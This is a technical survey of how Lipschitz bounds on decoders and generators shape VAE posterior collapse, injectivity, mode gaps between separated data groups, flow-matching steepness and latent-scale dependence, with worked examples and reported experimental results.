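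which compares the slopes of the two log densities at codes drawn from the prior. Suppose that the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance 1 and that the output has as many coordinates as the code. For decoders of the special form described below, the theorem is then

F ≥ m² ∫ ‖x − D(z)‖² p(z) dz.

The integral is the average squared distance between the data point x and the decoding of a random code. It cannot be zero, because an injective decoder cannot output x for every code. The full theorem covers all exponential-family output distributions, with x replaced by a summary statistic of x.

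To prove it, take logarithms in Bayes' rule and differentiate with respect to z. The term p(x) disappears, leaving

∇ log p(z|x) − ∇ log p(z) = ∇ log p(x|z) = J(z)ᵀ(x − D(z)).

Because of the floor, every singular value of the square matrix J(z) is at least m, so the right-hand side has length at least m‖x − D(z)‖. Squaring this bound and averaging over the prior gives the theorem. For the linear decoder the two sides are equal, and F = w²(x² + w²). At x = 1, F is about 0.01 for w = 0.1, 2 for w = 1 and 90 for w = 3.

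F can be large even when the code is uninformative. If the posterior were the prior plus a very fine, shallow ripple, the slopes of the log densities would differ greatly, but x would carry almost no information about z and the KL divergence would be small. Kinoshita and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at least de/2 if F stays above some value e when both distributions are blurred with Gaussian noise of any variance up to d. A ripple alone cannot meet this condition because blurring would erase it.

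The theorem is also weaker for realistic decoders, which have many more outputs than code coordinates. For these decoders, J(z)ᵀ maps any error perpendicular to the surface of decoder outputs to zero. Kinoshita and colleagues prove only that F has a lower bound in this case, and that this bound rises with the floor of the decoder's first part.

To build a decoder with a known floor, they start from an input-convex network C(z). This is a network with a single output that is always a convex function of its input, because the weights between its hidden layers are nonnegative and its activations are convex and never decrease. Adding (m/2)‖z‖² makes the function strongly convex, and the decoder is the gradient of the sum:

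D(z) = ∇C(z) + mz.

Convexity means that (∇C(z) − ∇C(z′))·(z − z′) is never negative. Hence

(D(z) − D(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ m‖z − z′‖²,

and since a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, ‖D(z) − D(z′)‖ ≥ m‖z − z′‖. In one dimension, for example, C(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) gives the sigmoid plus mz, whose slope always lies between m and m + ¼.

A gradient has as many outputs as inputs, so to get from a short code to a larger output, the decoder applies one gradient network to the code, pads the result with zeros and applies a second, larger network. Padding preserves distances, so the decoder's lower limit is the product of the two networks' lower limits. Wang and colleagues had used the same design with m = 0, which does not strictly guarantee injectivity, because a convex function can be linear over a region, where its gradient is constant.

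### What raising the floor did

Kinoshita and colleagues first drew 10,000 points from each of two Gaussian clusters centred at (0, 0) and (10, 10). When the clusters had a standard deviation of 5 or more and overlapped heavily, the design with m = 0 had almost zero Fisher divergence and assigned points to clusters less accurately. Raising m increased the divergence and generally improved the accuracy.

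They then trained models on synthetic text, on Fashion-MNIST and on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each cell below gives the KL divergence from the prior, then the negative log-likelihood (lower is better). The left column gives the floor for each of the decoder's two parts, so the floor for the whole decoder is the square of that number.

| Floor of each part | Synthetic text | Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot |
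|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 / 56.7 | 9.5 / 237.3 | 15.8 / 135.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 / 40.5 | 10.0 / 240.3 | 20.7 / 129.9 |
| 1.5 | 3.80 / 44.5 | 11.0 / 234.4 | 25.2 / 126.5 |
| 5 | 8.13 / 52.3 | 14.3 / 243.7 | 26.2 / 128.4 |

The KL divergence rises with the floor on all three datasets, so the floor controls it even though the theory's guarantee covers only the Fisher divergence. The fit is best at a moderate floor. With no floor, the Fashion-MNIST model did not learn bags as a separate category. With a floor of 1.5 it generated all ten categories, and with a floor of 5 its samples were poor.

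More information in the code did not always make it more useful. When Kinoshita and colleagues used the model's ten learned clusters to classify Fashion-MNIST images, accuracy rose from 56% with no floor to 64% with a floor of 1.5. It fell to 12% with a floor of 5, even though the KL divergence was highest there. An ordinary VAE also scored 12%, and random guessing would score 10%.

Lowering the floor during training whenever the decoder reached it gave the best fit on text (39.6) and Omniglot (117.7). This suggests that a fixed floor helps training avoid a bad solution but can be too strict by the end.

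### A local floor from reconstructing codes

A single floor for the whole latent space is stricter than necessary, according to Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*. Some data points need a precise code and others do not. They ask only that, near each code z in the region where the prior puts most of its probability, the decoder stretches distances by a factor between 1/L(z) and L(z). Their model, LRVAE, can use any architecture, because it pursues this goal with an extra loss instead of a special decoder:

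‖E(D(z)) − z‖², where E(x) here is the mean code that the encoder assigns to x.

The extra loss measures how much a code changes when it is decoded and the output is encoded again, which reverses the usual order. If two codes gave the same output, the encoder could recover at most one of them. This loss is easier to reduce than the usual one and can dominate early training, so Song and colleagues raise its weight gradually from zero.

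How high a floor this creates depends on the encoder. If the encoder recovers every code exactly and has Lipschitz constant K, then

‖z − z′‖ = ‖E(D(z)) − E(D(z′))‖ ≤ K ‖D(z) − D(z′)‖,

so the decoder's floor is at least 1/K. Song and colleagues' theorem leaves K out and concludes that small losses make the decoder nearly distance-preserving. The pair D(z) = 0.01z and E(x) = 100x is a counterexample. Both reconstruction losses are zero, but the decoder shrinks every distance a hundredfold.

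They also argue that a local floor keeps the KL divergence away from zero, which would improve on a guarantee about Fisher divergence. For C code coordinates, output noise σ and a smallest singular value s, let λ = 1 + s²/σ². Approximating the posterior by a Gaussian, they obtain a lower bound of (C/2) log λ. The derivation discards a negative term, and with that term restored the bound is

(C/2)(log λ + 1/λ − 1).

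In the linear example with w = 1 and x = 0, the KL divergence is 0.097, which equals the corrected bound and is well below the original bound of 0.35. The corrected bound is still positive whenever s is positive, so the conclusion still holds, but with a smaller margin.

On Omniglot, the extra loss raised the share of active coordinates from 0.06 in an ordinary VAE to 0.86, while the KL divergence rose from 2.3 to 7.8. One of Kinoshita and colleagues' decoders reached 0.97 with a KL divergence of 110. Song and colleagues regard such a large divergence as a sign of poor regularisation, since the codes no longer resemble the prior used to generate new ones. A VAE with a tenth of the usual KL weight had nearly as many active coordinates (0.85) as LRVAE, and by their estimate its codes shared more information with the data. LRVAE's advantage was that its codes stayed closer to the prior. The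 weight on the loss does not determine L(z), as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so a designer cannot choose a lower limit in advance.

### Distant codes that give the same output

A floor at each code does not add up to a floor for the whole decoder. Consider

D(z) = (cos z, sin z).

The decoder D(z) = (cos z, sin z) has Jacobian (−sin z, cos z), a column of length 1 at every z, so it preserves the length of every infinitesimal step. But it wraps the line of codes around a circle, so D(0) = D(2π). The codes 3.1 and −3.1 are 6.2 apart, but their outputs are only 0.083 apart.

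Unlike a lower limit, an upper limit that holds locally also holds between distant codes, because the small changes in output along the line between two codes can cancel but cannot add up to more than their combined length. In Kinoshita and colleagues' gradient networks, these changes cannot cancel completely, because every small step along the line moves the output partly in the line's direction. LRVAE's local condition still allows a decoder to wrap a line of codes around a circle, so that distant codes produce the same output. Its loss discourages such overlaps, but only at the codes it samples.

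Overlap differs from posterior collapse because the output still carries a lot of information about the code. An output at (−1, 0) narrows the code down to the neighbourhoods of π and −π, but does not determine which of the two contains it.

*Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder with Injectivity Guarantee* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoencoder that handles the two requirements separately. The motivation is that an encoder may map distant parts of the data to nearly the same codes early in training, and the decoder must then change very sharply to tell them apart. Training often gets stuck in this state. Penalties on the Jacobian do not help because they act on small steps, and the problem is between distant points.

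Their remedy is a separation criterion for the encoder. For any two data points at least δ apart, it requires

(distance between the codes) / (distance between the data points) > ε.

The method measures the distance between two data points along the shortest path within the data, which it estimates by linking each training point to its neighbours. Zhan and colleagues prove that a continuous encoder on a closed and bounded data surface is injective if and only if, for every δ > 0, some ε > 0 satisfies the criterion. One training penalty applies only to pairs of points that violate the criterion. Multiplying all codes by a large number would satisfy it trivially, so a second penalty discourages the encoder from expanding distances.

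The method also penalises the decoder whenever a singular value of its Jacobian is outside the range from 1/κ to κ. When κ = 1, the decoder must preserve the length of every small step to avoid the penalty. Larger values of κ allow more distortion.

The main test used the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, which a good encoder should unroll into a two-dimensional latent space. With the singular-value penalty alone, the encoder failed to unroll the sheet. With the separation penalty alone, it unrolled the sheet but left irregular edges and uneven spacing. With both penalties, it recovered almost the original sheet. As in the circle example, controlling small steps was not enough to keep distant parts of the sheet apart.

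The advantage over other methods was largest with few data points. Zhan and colleagues measured the share of each point's nearest neighbours on the sheet that remained its neighbours in latent space. With 400 training points, the share was 0.92, compared with 0.73 for the next best of five graph-based methods, which tries to keep all distance ratios constant. With 3,000 points, the shares were 0.98 and 0.95.

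To test the effect of a shift in the data, they rotated and rescaled an image of a handwritten 3 and trained on either evenly or unevenly spaced angles. Only the Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder arranged the codes in concentric circles both times, so its advantage was in the overall shape of the latent space. With uneven angles, three other methods kept more neighbours together, and one of them also reconstructed the images better. All these datasets are small, and the table of distances between training points grows with the square of their number, so the method would need approximations for a large image collection.

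### What a floor costs

**Restricted architectures.** A gradient network has a symmetric Jacobian, which excludes some harmless functions. For example, it cannot rotate the plane by a quarter turn in one step, even though that rotation preserves every distance. Wang and colleagues argue that their two-part design can still generate any distribution that an ordinary VAE can, but their argument covers m = 0, and raising m shrinks the set of available decoders. Training is also slower because it must differentiate through a gradient. Wang and colleagues estimate that the computation may grow with the square of the number of parameters instead of in proportion to it. Song and colleagues saw artefacts in images from both earlier designs, although they had replaced the original mixture prior with a single Gaussian. Penalties avoid these architectural restrictions but don't guarantee a lower limit.

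Collapse is sometimes appropriate. If the data vary along one direction and the code has two coordinates, an ordinary VAE can leave one coordinate unused. A floor prevents this and makes the spare coordinate add variation that the data lack. Suppose the data have variance 1 in the extra direction, all of it noise. With the decoder's noise variance fixed at 1, a floor of 1 raises the predicted variance to at least 2, which lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.10 per data point. A floor of 5 lowers it by 1.15. A designer who imposes a floor on every direction therefore needs a fairly good idea of how many coordinates the data require.

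Preserving distances exactly (κ = 1) can take many more coordinates than the data have degrees of freedom. Zhan and colleagues cite Nash's embedding theorem, under which guaranteeing this for every k-dimensional surface takes between k(k + 1)/2 and k(3k + 11)/2 coordinates, or between 55 and 205 for k = 10. Particular datasets may need fewer, and the Swiss roll needs only two because it is a rolled-up flat sheet. If some distortion is acceptable, 2k coordinates (20 for k = 10) are enough for any k-dimensional surface, but this guarantee sets no limit on κ, so the distortion could be severe.

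A fixed prior also distorts distances. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Preserving Encoder/Decoder In Latent Generative Models*, point out that an encoder cannot map a mixture of separate Gaussians to a single Gaussian while roughly preserving distances, because some distant points must end up with nearby codes. They first train the encoder to preserve distances, without a prior, and then train the decoder. A separate model then has to learn the distribution of the codes.

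A latent code can be informative even if a person cannot interpret its coordinates. For any rotation R of the latent space, the decoder D(Rz) has the same lower and upper Lipschitz bounds as D(z), and with a standard Gaussian prior it generates the same distribution of outputs. If one coordinate of D(z) controls a face's age and another its pose, each of those coordinates in D(Rz) may change both. Wang and colleagues also note that their guarantee does not make the model's parameters identifiable.

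When Zhan and colleagues added their penalties to a VAE on the Swiss roll, a score for how well individual coordinates match individual underlying factors rose from 0.53 to 0.83. But the factors are the two directions along the sheet, and neither the separation criterion nor the singular-value condition favours those directions over any rotated pair.

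## The case that data in separate groups needs a steep decoder

Limiting a decoder's steepness causes a further problem when the data fall into separate groups, such as images of threes and images of sevens. VAEs and GANs usually draw their codes from a single Gaussian, which has no gaps. A continuous decoder maps this Gaussian to a connected set of outputs, so if it covers both groups, some codes must decode to outputs that lie between them and resemble no real data. A steeper decoder can send fewer codes to these outputs. Several researchers have proved the minimum share of codes that a decoder of limited steepness must send there.

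### Why some outputs fall in the gap

Khayatkhoei, Singh and Elgammal (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, illustrate the problem with data that equal −2 or 2 with equal probability and codes z spread evenly between −1 and 1. The ideal generator jumps from −2 to 2 at z = 0. A continuous generator that produces both values must also produce every value in between. If its Lipschitz constant is L, moving from −2 to 2 takes an interval of codes at least 4/L long. The codes span a length of 2, so the share of outputs that wrongly fall between the two values is at least 2/L, or half for L = 4 and 5% for L = 40. The generator can avoid these errors by producing only one of the two values, a failure called mode dropping.

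The same thing happens with longer codes. Along any path from a code that decodes into group A to one that decodes into group B, the output has to leave A before it can enter B. A layer of codes that decode into neither group therefore separates the codes for A from the codes for B. If the groups are D apart, the Lipschitz condition makes this layer at least D/L thick.

The probability the layer holds depends on its position as well as its thickness. A layer far out in the tail of the Gaussian holds very little, but then one of the groups receives almost no codes. Finding the best compromise requires a theorem about Gaussian distributions.

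### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Let γ(A) be the probability that a standard Gaussian code falls in the set A, and let A_r contain every code within distance r of A. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ for its density. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, is

γ(A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(γ(A)) + r).

The two sides are equal if A is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For example, a half-space with probability 0.5 grows to Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 when r = 1, and any other set with probability 0.5 grows to at least that. This holds for any number of code coordinates.

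Salmona and colleagues carry the inequality over to the outputs. Let B be a set of outputs and A the set of codes that decode into it. A code within r/L of A decodes to within r of B, because the decoder stretches distances by at most L. Writing P for the distribution of the outputs, this gives

P(B_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(B)) + r/L).

Subtracting P(B), dividing by r and letting r shrink to zero turns this into a statement about the boundary of B:

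L × (probability per unit of thickness at the boundary of B) ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(P(B))).

If half the outputs lie on each side of a boundary, the right-hand side is φ(0), or about 0.4, so L must be large when very few outputs lie near the boundary.

### Two Gaussian groups

Suppose the data come from two equally likely Gaussians of unit variance whose centres are d apart. Let B be the half-space on one side of the midpoint, so that P(B) = ½. The density of the data at the dividing plane is φ(d/2), which equals φ(0)e^(−d²/8). A decoder that reproduces this distribution exactly must therefore satisfy

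L ≥ e^(d²/8).

| Distance between centres | Share of data within 1 of the dividing plane | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 7.4 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 90 |
| 8 | 0.13% | 2,981 |

The decoder in the last row is steep because it has to spread a very narrow slice of codes over a length of 2. This central slice holds 0.13% of the probability and is only about 0.0034 wide, so the average slope across it is about 590. The slope at the exact centre is 2,981. In one dimension, the bound is tight, because a decoder that sends each quantile of the codes to the same quantile of the data attains it.

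Tighter groups need a steeper decoder. For two groups a distance d apart, each with standard deviation σ, the lower bound on the decoder's Lipschitz constant is σe^(d²/(8σ²)). If the groups are 4 apart, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 raises the bound from 7.4 to about 1,490. Groups of unequal size need a less steep decoder. If one group has 90% of the data, the bound falls by 56%.

### How close a gentler decoder can get

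Few applications need an exact match. For two Gaussians 20 apart, the bound exceeds 10²¹, but almost all of that steepness would be needed only to reproduce data so rare that no one would ever see them. A more useful question is how far the outputs must be from the data for a given L.

Salmona and colleagues answer it in terms of total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two equally likely groups whose nearest points are D apart, they prove that

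total variation ≥ Φ(D/(2L)) − ½.

With D = 10, this is 0.34 for L = 5 and 0.04 for L = 50.

These bounds are not tight, as Salmona and colleagues acknowledge. For a decoder that serves both groups equally, the isoperimetric inequality gives twice as much. The layer between the two sets of codes holds the least probability when it is flat and centred on the origin, and even then it holds

2Φ(D/(2L)) − 1,

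which is 68% for L = 5 and 8% for L = 50. A decoder that reproduces one group perfectly and ignores the other has a total variation of 0.5. At L = 5 it is therefore closer to the data, by this measure, than any decoder that divides its outputs equally between the groups. Mode dropping can thus follow from a tight limit on steepness even if training works as intended.

When the Lipschitz constant L is much larger than the gap D, the wasted share is about 0.4 × D/L. Keeping it to 1% therefore requires L to be about 40 times D.

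### Experiments with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

In 2022 Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 points from two unit Gaussians centred at −m and m. For m = 10, the VAE produced both groups but also many points between them. The GAN produced few points in the gap but missed parts of the data. The diffusion model had neither problem.

The measured Lipschitz constants explain the contrast between the VAE and the GAN. The GAN's generator was much steeper than the VAE's decoder, possibly because VAE training implicitly penalizes the decoder's Jacobian. Both models put about as little probability between the groups as the isoperimetric inequality allows for their steepness. As m grew, both models' constants were soon far below the value needed to match the data distribution exactly.

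Salmona and colleagues also limited the GAN's steepness directly. When spectral normalisation kept the generator's Lipschitz constant below 1, the generator concentrated on one group. It began to produce both groups when penalties steered the constant toward 5, 15 and 25, but training became more prone to collapse.

The results on images were similar but less clear-cut. One dataset contained 20,000 noisy copies of two pictures, a 3 and a 7, and neither the VAE nor the GAN reproduced it properly. All the models did better on the full set of handwritten threes and sevens, perhaps because those groups are less separated. The diffusion model kept the two digits apart on both datasets but produced them in the wrong proportions.

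### Rejecting codes where the decoder is steep

An engineer can keep the decoder unchanged and discard the codes in the layer. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* that a generator crosses the gap quickly because this minimizes the number of wasted codes, so a large Jacobian suggests that the output lies between groups. They estimate the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian by adding small random changes to the code, usually ten, and measuring how far the output moves. They then reject the codes with the highest values. This removes the layer from the Gaussian cloud, and the remaining codes can form separate pieces.

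For a GAN trained on nine Gaussian clusters, rejecting the 30% of codes where the generator was steepest left almost no outputs outside the clusters. On images, Tanielian and colleagues measured precision, the share of generated images that are close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that are close to generated ones. Rejecting a fifth of the codes raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% on handwritten digits and from 86.3% to 89.8% on Fashion-MNIST. Recall fell by about 2 points on the digits and 3 on Fashion-MNIST, and FID worsened on both datasets. Tanielian and colleagues argue that FID is poorly suited to such data because it summarises each set of images as a single Gaussian.

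The method needs no retraining, and it also worked on BigGAN. For ImageNet classes with varied images, such as bubbles, it did better than the usual practice of drawing codes closer to the centre of the Gaussian. The usual practice worked well for parachutes, a more uniform class. The method needs about 14 decoder passes per image kept, if each candidate takes 11 passes and a fifth are rejected. A steep region can also contain rare but genuine images, which may be why recall fell.

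### Rearranging or splitting the latent cloud

With more than two groups, the shape of the layers matters. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2023) applies a theorem that Milman and Neeman published in 2022. The theorem covers dividing a Gaussian cloud into m equally likely regions, where m is at most one more than the number of code coordinates. The probability near the boundaries is lowest when each code is assigned to the nearest of m equidistant points. With three groups and two coordinates, the regions are three 120-degree sectors that meet at the origin.

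Trained GANs come close to this arrangement. Issenhuth and colleagues found that a linear classifier could predict the class of a generated image from its code about 90% of the time for handwritten digits and 71% of the time for the better of two CIFAR-10 generators. Among CIFAR-10 generators of different widths, the classifier's accuracy correlated with precision at 0.98. But width could have improved both, so this is weak evidence that the arrangement itself raises precision.

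A good arrangement minimises the probability in the layers but cannot reduce it to zero, so Issenhuth and colleagues also reject codes near the boundaries, both during and after training. Another approach replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of several, which in the ideal case removes the need for a steep decoder. For example, if half the codes come from a unit Gaussian centred at −5 and half from one centred at 5, the decoder D(z) = z reproduces two data groups 10 apart with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A decoder that produced the same data from a single Gaussian would need a constant of at least 268,000.

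In practice the gains were smaller. The table gives results for TransGAN, a GAN built from transformers, on CIFAR-10.

| Codes | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 72.8% | 62.6% | 8.9 |
| Steepest codes rejected | 73.3% | 61.2% | 8.8 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 74.6% | 58.6% | 9.8 |
| Boundary codes rejected | 74.9% | 59.2% | 9.2 |

Every method gained precision and lost recall. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the mixture lowered precision slightly. A mixture prior helps only if its components correspond to the groups in the data, and the designer seldom knows the number or size of those groups. Class labels supply some of this information, so a generator that receives the label along with the code doesn't have to be as steep to separate the groups.

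Two-stage generators can also avoid a steep decoder, but the bound still applies to the whole map from Gaussian noise to output. If the encoder places threes and sevens in separate parts of latent space, the decoder need not be steep, but the second model must then split a Gaussian cloud into separate groups of codes.

### Building steepness from gentle steps

That second model is usually a diffusion or flow-matching model, which turns noise into data gradually. In flow matching, a network supplies a velocity v(x, t) for every point and time, and generation follows

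dx/dt = v(x, t)

for one unit of time. Suppose that v has Lipschitz constant K in x at every moment. The distance between two moving points then grows at a rate of at most K times the distance itself, so over the whole run it grows by a factor of at most e^K. The field v(x) = Kx attains this limit. With K = 8 the factor is 2,981, which is what two unit Gaussians 8 apart require.

For Gaussians a distance d apart, the velocity field thus needs a Lipschitz constant of at least d²/8, whereas a one-step decoder needs e^(d²/8). Salmona and colleagues give a similar explanation for the fairly small Lipschitz constant of their diffusion model's network. The model applied the network many times, so the complete map was probably much steeper.

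The limit on how far the complete map can stretch distances also depends on the number of steps. If a computer divides the run into N equal steps, each one stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + K/N. For K = 8, the complete map's constant is at most 9 with one step, 357 with ten and about 2,200 with a hundred. A sampler with very few steps therefore needs a steeper network to separate the same groups.

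The isoperimetric inequality still applies. The complete map is continuous, so some outputs fall in the gap between groups, though possibly too few to notice. If a sampler adds fresh noise at every step, one can treat all the noise as a single long Gaussian code and apply the inequality to that code.

*A Lagrangian View of Flow Matching* (2026) works through an example with two data points, −1 and 1. Its time runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for data, and a partly noisy point is x = (1 − t)x₀ + tz, where x₀ is the data point and z is standard Gaussian noise. The best estimate of x₀ from x is the average of −1 and 1 weighted by their probabilities, which comes to

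tanh(x(1 − t)/t²).

At x = 0, the slope of this estimate is 0.12 when t = 0.9, 2 when t = 0.5 and 90 when t = 0.1. Paths that start from z = −2 or z = 2 are nearly straight. The estimate is therefore steep only for points that are still near the middle late in the run.

A general theorem also allows the velocity field to become steep late in the run. Stéphanovitch proves in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) that, under certain conditions on the data and the noise schedule, the field's Lipschitz constant is finite at every moment before the end, and its bound grows like 1 divided by the time remaining. If the constant equals 1 divided by the time remaining, a run that stops with 0.001 of its time left can stretch distances a thousandfold.

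This steepness also amplifies errors. If the network's velocity is off by at most ε everywhere, the final output is off by at most ε(e^K − 1)/K. For K = 8 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 3.7, nearly half the distance between the two groups in the example above. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) cites several earlier analyses in which the velocity field's Lipschitz constant controls the error in the generated distribution. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) suggests using a lower bound on this constant to identify distributions that flow matching cannot learn at a good rate. The paper leaves open whether networks with a controlled constant can approximate steeper velocity fields well enough.

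### Recent measurements in robot control

Robot control offers a clear test because a robot often has several good options whose average is bad. If it can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average route leads into the obstacle. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate demonstrated routes in four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. A network that predicted a single route failed every time on all four tasks.

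For generators that turn Gaussian noise into a route, they prove a trade-off between steepness and invalid outputs. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two groups of valid routes, and let N be the number of groups that each receive more than a share τ of the outputs. If a share b of the outputs falls outside every group, then

L × b ≥ (N − 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With τ = 0.01, L/Δ must be at least 1.3 for 2 groups, 4 for 4 groups and 20 for 16 groups to keep b to 1%. The table compares these values with the steepness Datres and colleagues measured on transitions between groups in a flow-based generator.

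| Task | Groups | L/Δ needed for 1% invalid | L/Δ measured | Invalid share of transitions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1.3 | 7.9 | negligible | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 20 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 20 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The generator was steep enough in the two easier tasks and far too gentle in the other two, where it failed more than half the time. This fits the theory, but the tasks with 16 routes are also harder in other ways. The measured steepness values are only lower bounds, since they come from sampled transitions.

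Generating in many steps did not solve the harder tasks. Averaged over three training runs, the flow-based generator succeeded 49% of the time on Radial and 44% on Corridor, while a VAE that decoded Gaussian codes in one step scored 48% and 47%. A VAE whose codes came from a separate flow model scored 46% and 48%. A many-step model can be much steeper than the network it applies at each step, but training does not always make it steep enough.

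### Too much steepness with too little data

Any training set is a finite number of separate points, even if the data it was drawn from are connected. A model that fits every point exactly has to cross a gap between each pair of neighbours, so it can be steep where the real data have no gap.

In *Latent Iterative Refinement Flow*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) saw this in flow-matching models trained on 20 or 50 points from a two-dimensional spiral. The velocity field had sharp peaks around the training points and drew nearby paths into them, so the models reproduced those points instead of filling in the spiral. They report similar behaviour on photographs of faces, but did not measure Lipschitz constants.

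Their remedy fills the gaps between training codes instead of limiting the steepness of the network. At regular intervals during training, the model generates new codes and pulls each one toward an average of its nearest neighbours in the training set. Codes that needed only a small correction join the training set. With 100 training faces, this lowered FID from 50.1 to 35.0 in the same latent space. Recall, measured against all 70,000 faces in the collection, rose only from 0.006 to 0.021, so the model still covered very little of the variety in real faces. The method also needs a latent space where averages of neighbouring codes decode to plausible images. With Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, it barely improved on ordinary flow matching.

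### When real data are separated enough

Salmona and colleagues consider it an open question whether natural images form separate groups. They point out that VAEs and GANs do well on CelebA without labels, which suggests that photographs of faces have no wide gaps between them. Issenhuth and colleagues offer evidence of separation in more varied collections. They extracted features from images with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, sorted the features into clusters with the k-means algorithm, and trained a linear classifier to recognise the clusters. The classifier was 98% accurate on handwritten digits and 94% accurate on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence of gaps, because k-means always divides space along flat boundaries, so a linear classifier could do well even if k-means had cut a single connected cloud into pieces.

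Pixel distance can also overstate the problem. Two 64×64 colour images that differ by 0.1 in every value are about 11 apart. If two groups of images had a gap that wide, keeping the wasted share to 1% would require a Lipschitz constant of about 440. But a viewer might accept an output halfway between two such images, since it differs from each by only 0.05 per value. The bound still counts that output as wasted because it lies outside the data.

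In robot control, Datres and colleagues estimated the number of groups directly by counting the distinct clusters among the actions that demonstrators took in similar situations. In five standard simulated benchmarks, the average number of clusters was between 1.0 and 1.23, so there was usually only one sensible action, and networks that predict a single action remained competitive. For a surgical robot that could grasp tissue on either side of a sensitive area, the estimate was 2.3 when they considered 30 steps at a time. On this task, the network that predicted a single action never succeeded.

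One generator in the surgical test learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time. Missing the other grasp did little harm because either one would do. But a generator that has to reproduce the full variety of its data will either miss groups or produce a noticeable share of invalid outputs if the gap between groups is wide compared with 1/40 of the Lipschitz constant.

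## The case for measuring sensitivity by place and direction

A decoder's Lipschitz constant is its steepness at the worst code, in the worst direction. Some researchers think this is the wrong quantity to control. Its value depends on an arbitrary choice of units, and it does not show where the decoder is steep or how steep it is in other directions.

### The constant depends on the units of the code

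Replacing E(x) with cE(x) and D(z) with D(z/c) leaves every reconstruction unchanged but divides the decoder's Lipschitz constant by c. An autoencoder with no restriction on its codes can therefore meet any positive bound on that constant without becoming more stable. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, remark that latent distances "lack physical units".

A limit on the size of the codes removes this freedom. *Analysis of the Decoder Width for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2023) considers decoders whose codes come from a bounded set. If no code is longer than S, two codes are at most 2S apart and their outputs at most 2SL apart. *Meshless Latent Dynamics Models for Model Order Reduction* (2026) uses this to find how large the latent space of a physical simulator must be. If the simulated state moves by as much as C, and reconstruction error accounts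 for at most ε of that, then

S ≥ (C − ε)/(2L).

For C = 20 and ε = 1, a decoder with L = 2 needs codes of length up to 4.75, and one with L = 1 needs codes of length up to 9.5. The codes in Barrett and colleagues' VAEs spread out for the same reason.

A VAE's prior makes rescaling expensive but not impossible. Suppose that the codes, noise included, have mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. Multiplying the codes and their noise by c preserves the reconstructions but raises the average KL term by

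½(c² − 1) − log c

per coordinate. Doubling the codes costs 0.81 per coordinate, or 52 for a code with 64 coordinates. With the KL weight of 10⁻⁶ that is common in image tokenizers, the cost in the training loss is only 0.00005, so the prior barely fixes the scale.

If the noise has a fixed size, doubling the codes halves the noise relative to them and makes reconstruction easier. *RB-LDC* (Jeong, Jeon and Kim, 2026) notes the same effect in latent diffusion, where scaling the codes shifts the signal-to-noise ratio of every direction equally. In any units, the product Lσ, where σ is the noise's standard deviation, limits how far one standard deviation of noise along any single direction can move the output.

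Even a strictly enforced prior fixes only the distribution of the codes, not their arrangement. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, rotates each code about the origin by an angle of sin(πr), where r is the code's distance from the origin. The rotated codes are still standard Gaussian, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation generates the same data. But the angle varies with r, so undoing the rotation can make the decoder steeper. For the two-dimensional decoder D(z) = z, which has steepness 1 everywhere, it raises the steepness at r = 2 to about 6.4. Farther out, the peaks in steepness grow without limit, so the new decoder has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

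Training a standard VAE would favour the original decoder in this example over the swirled one, because the encoder adds Gaussian noise, which suits the original better. Hauberg's conclusion that distances in a VAE's latent space are effectively arbitrary is therefore somewhat too strong for standard VAEs.

### Measures that do not depend on scale

Rescaling multiplies the encoder's constant by c and divides the decoder's by c, so the product of the two does not change. If reconstruction is exact, this product is at least 1. For any two different data points x and x′,

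‖x − x′‖ = ‖D(E(x)) − D(E(x′))‖ ≤ L_D ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ L_D L_E ‖x − x′‖,

and dividing by ‖x − x′‖ gives L_D L_E ≥ 1.

If one measures both constants only on the data points and their codes, then 1/L_E is the decoder's lower Lipschitz bound on those codes. The product of the two constants is therefore the ratio of the decoder's upper bound to its lower bound, and it equals 1 only if the decoder multiplies every distance by the same factor.

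Real autoencoders reconstruct approximately. If every reconstruction is within ε of its original, the same steps give

L_D L_E ≥ 1 − 2ε/‖x − x′‖.

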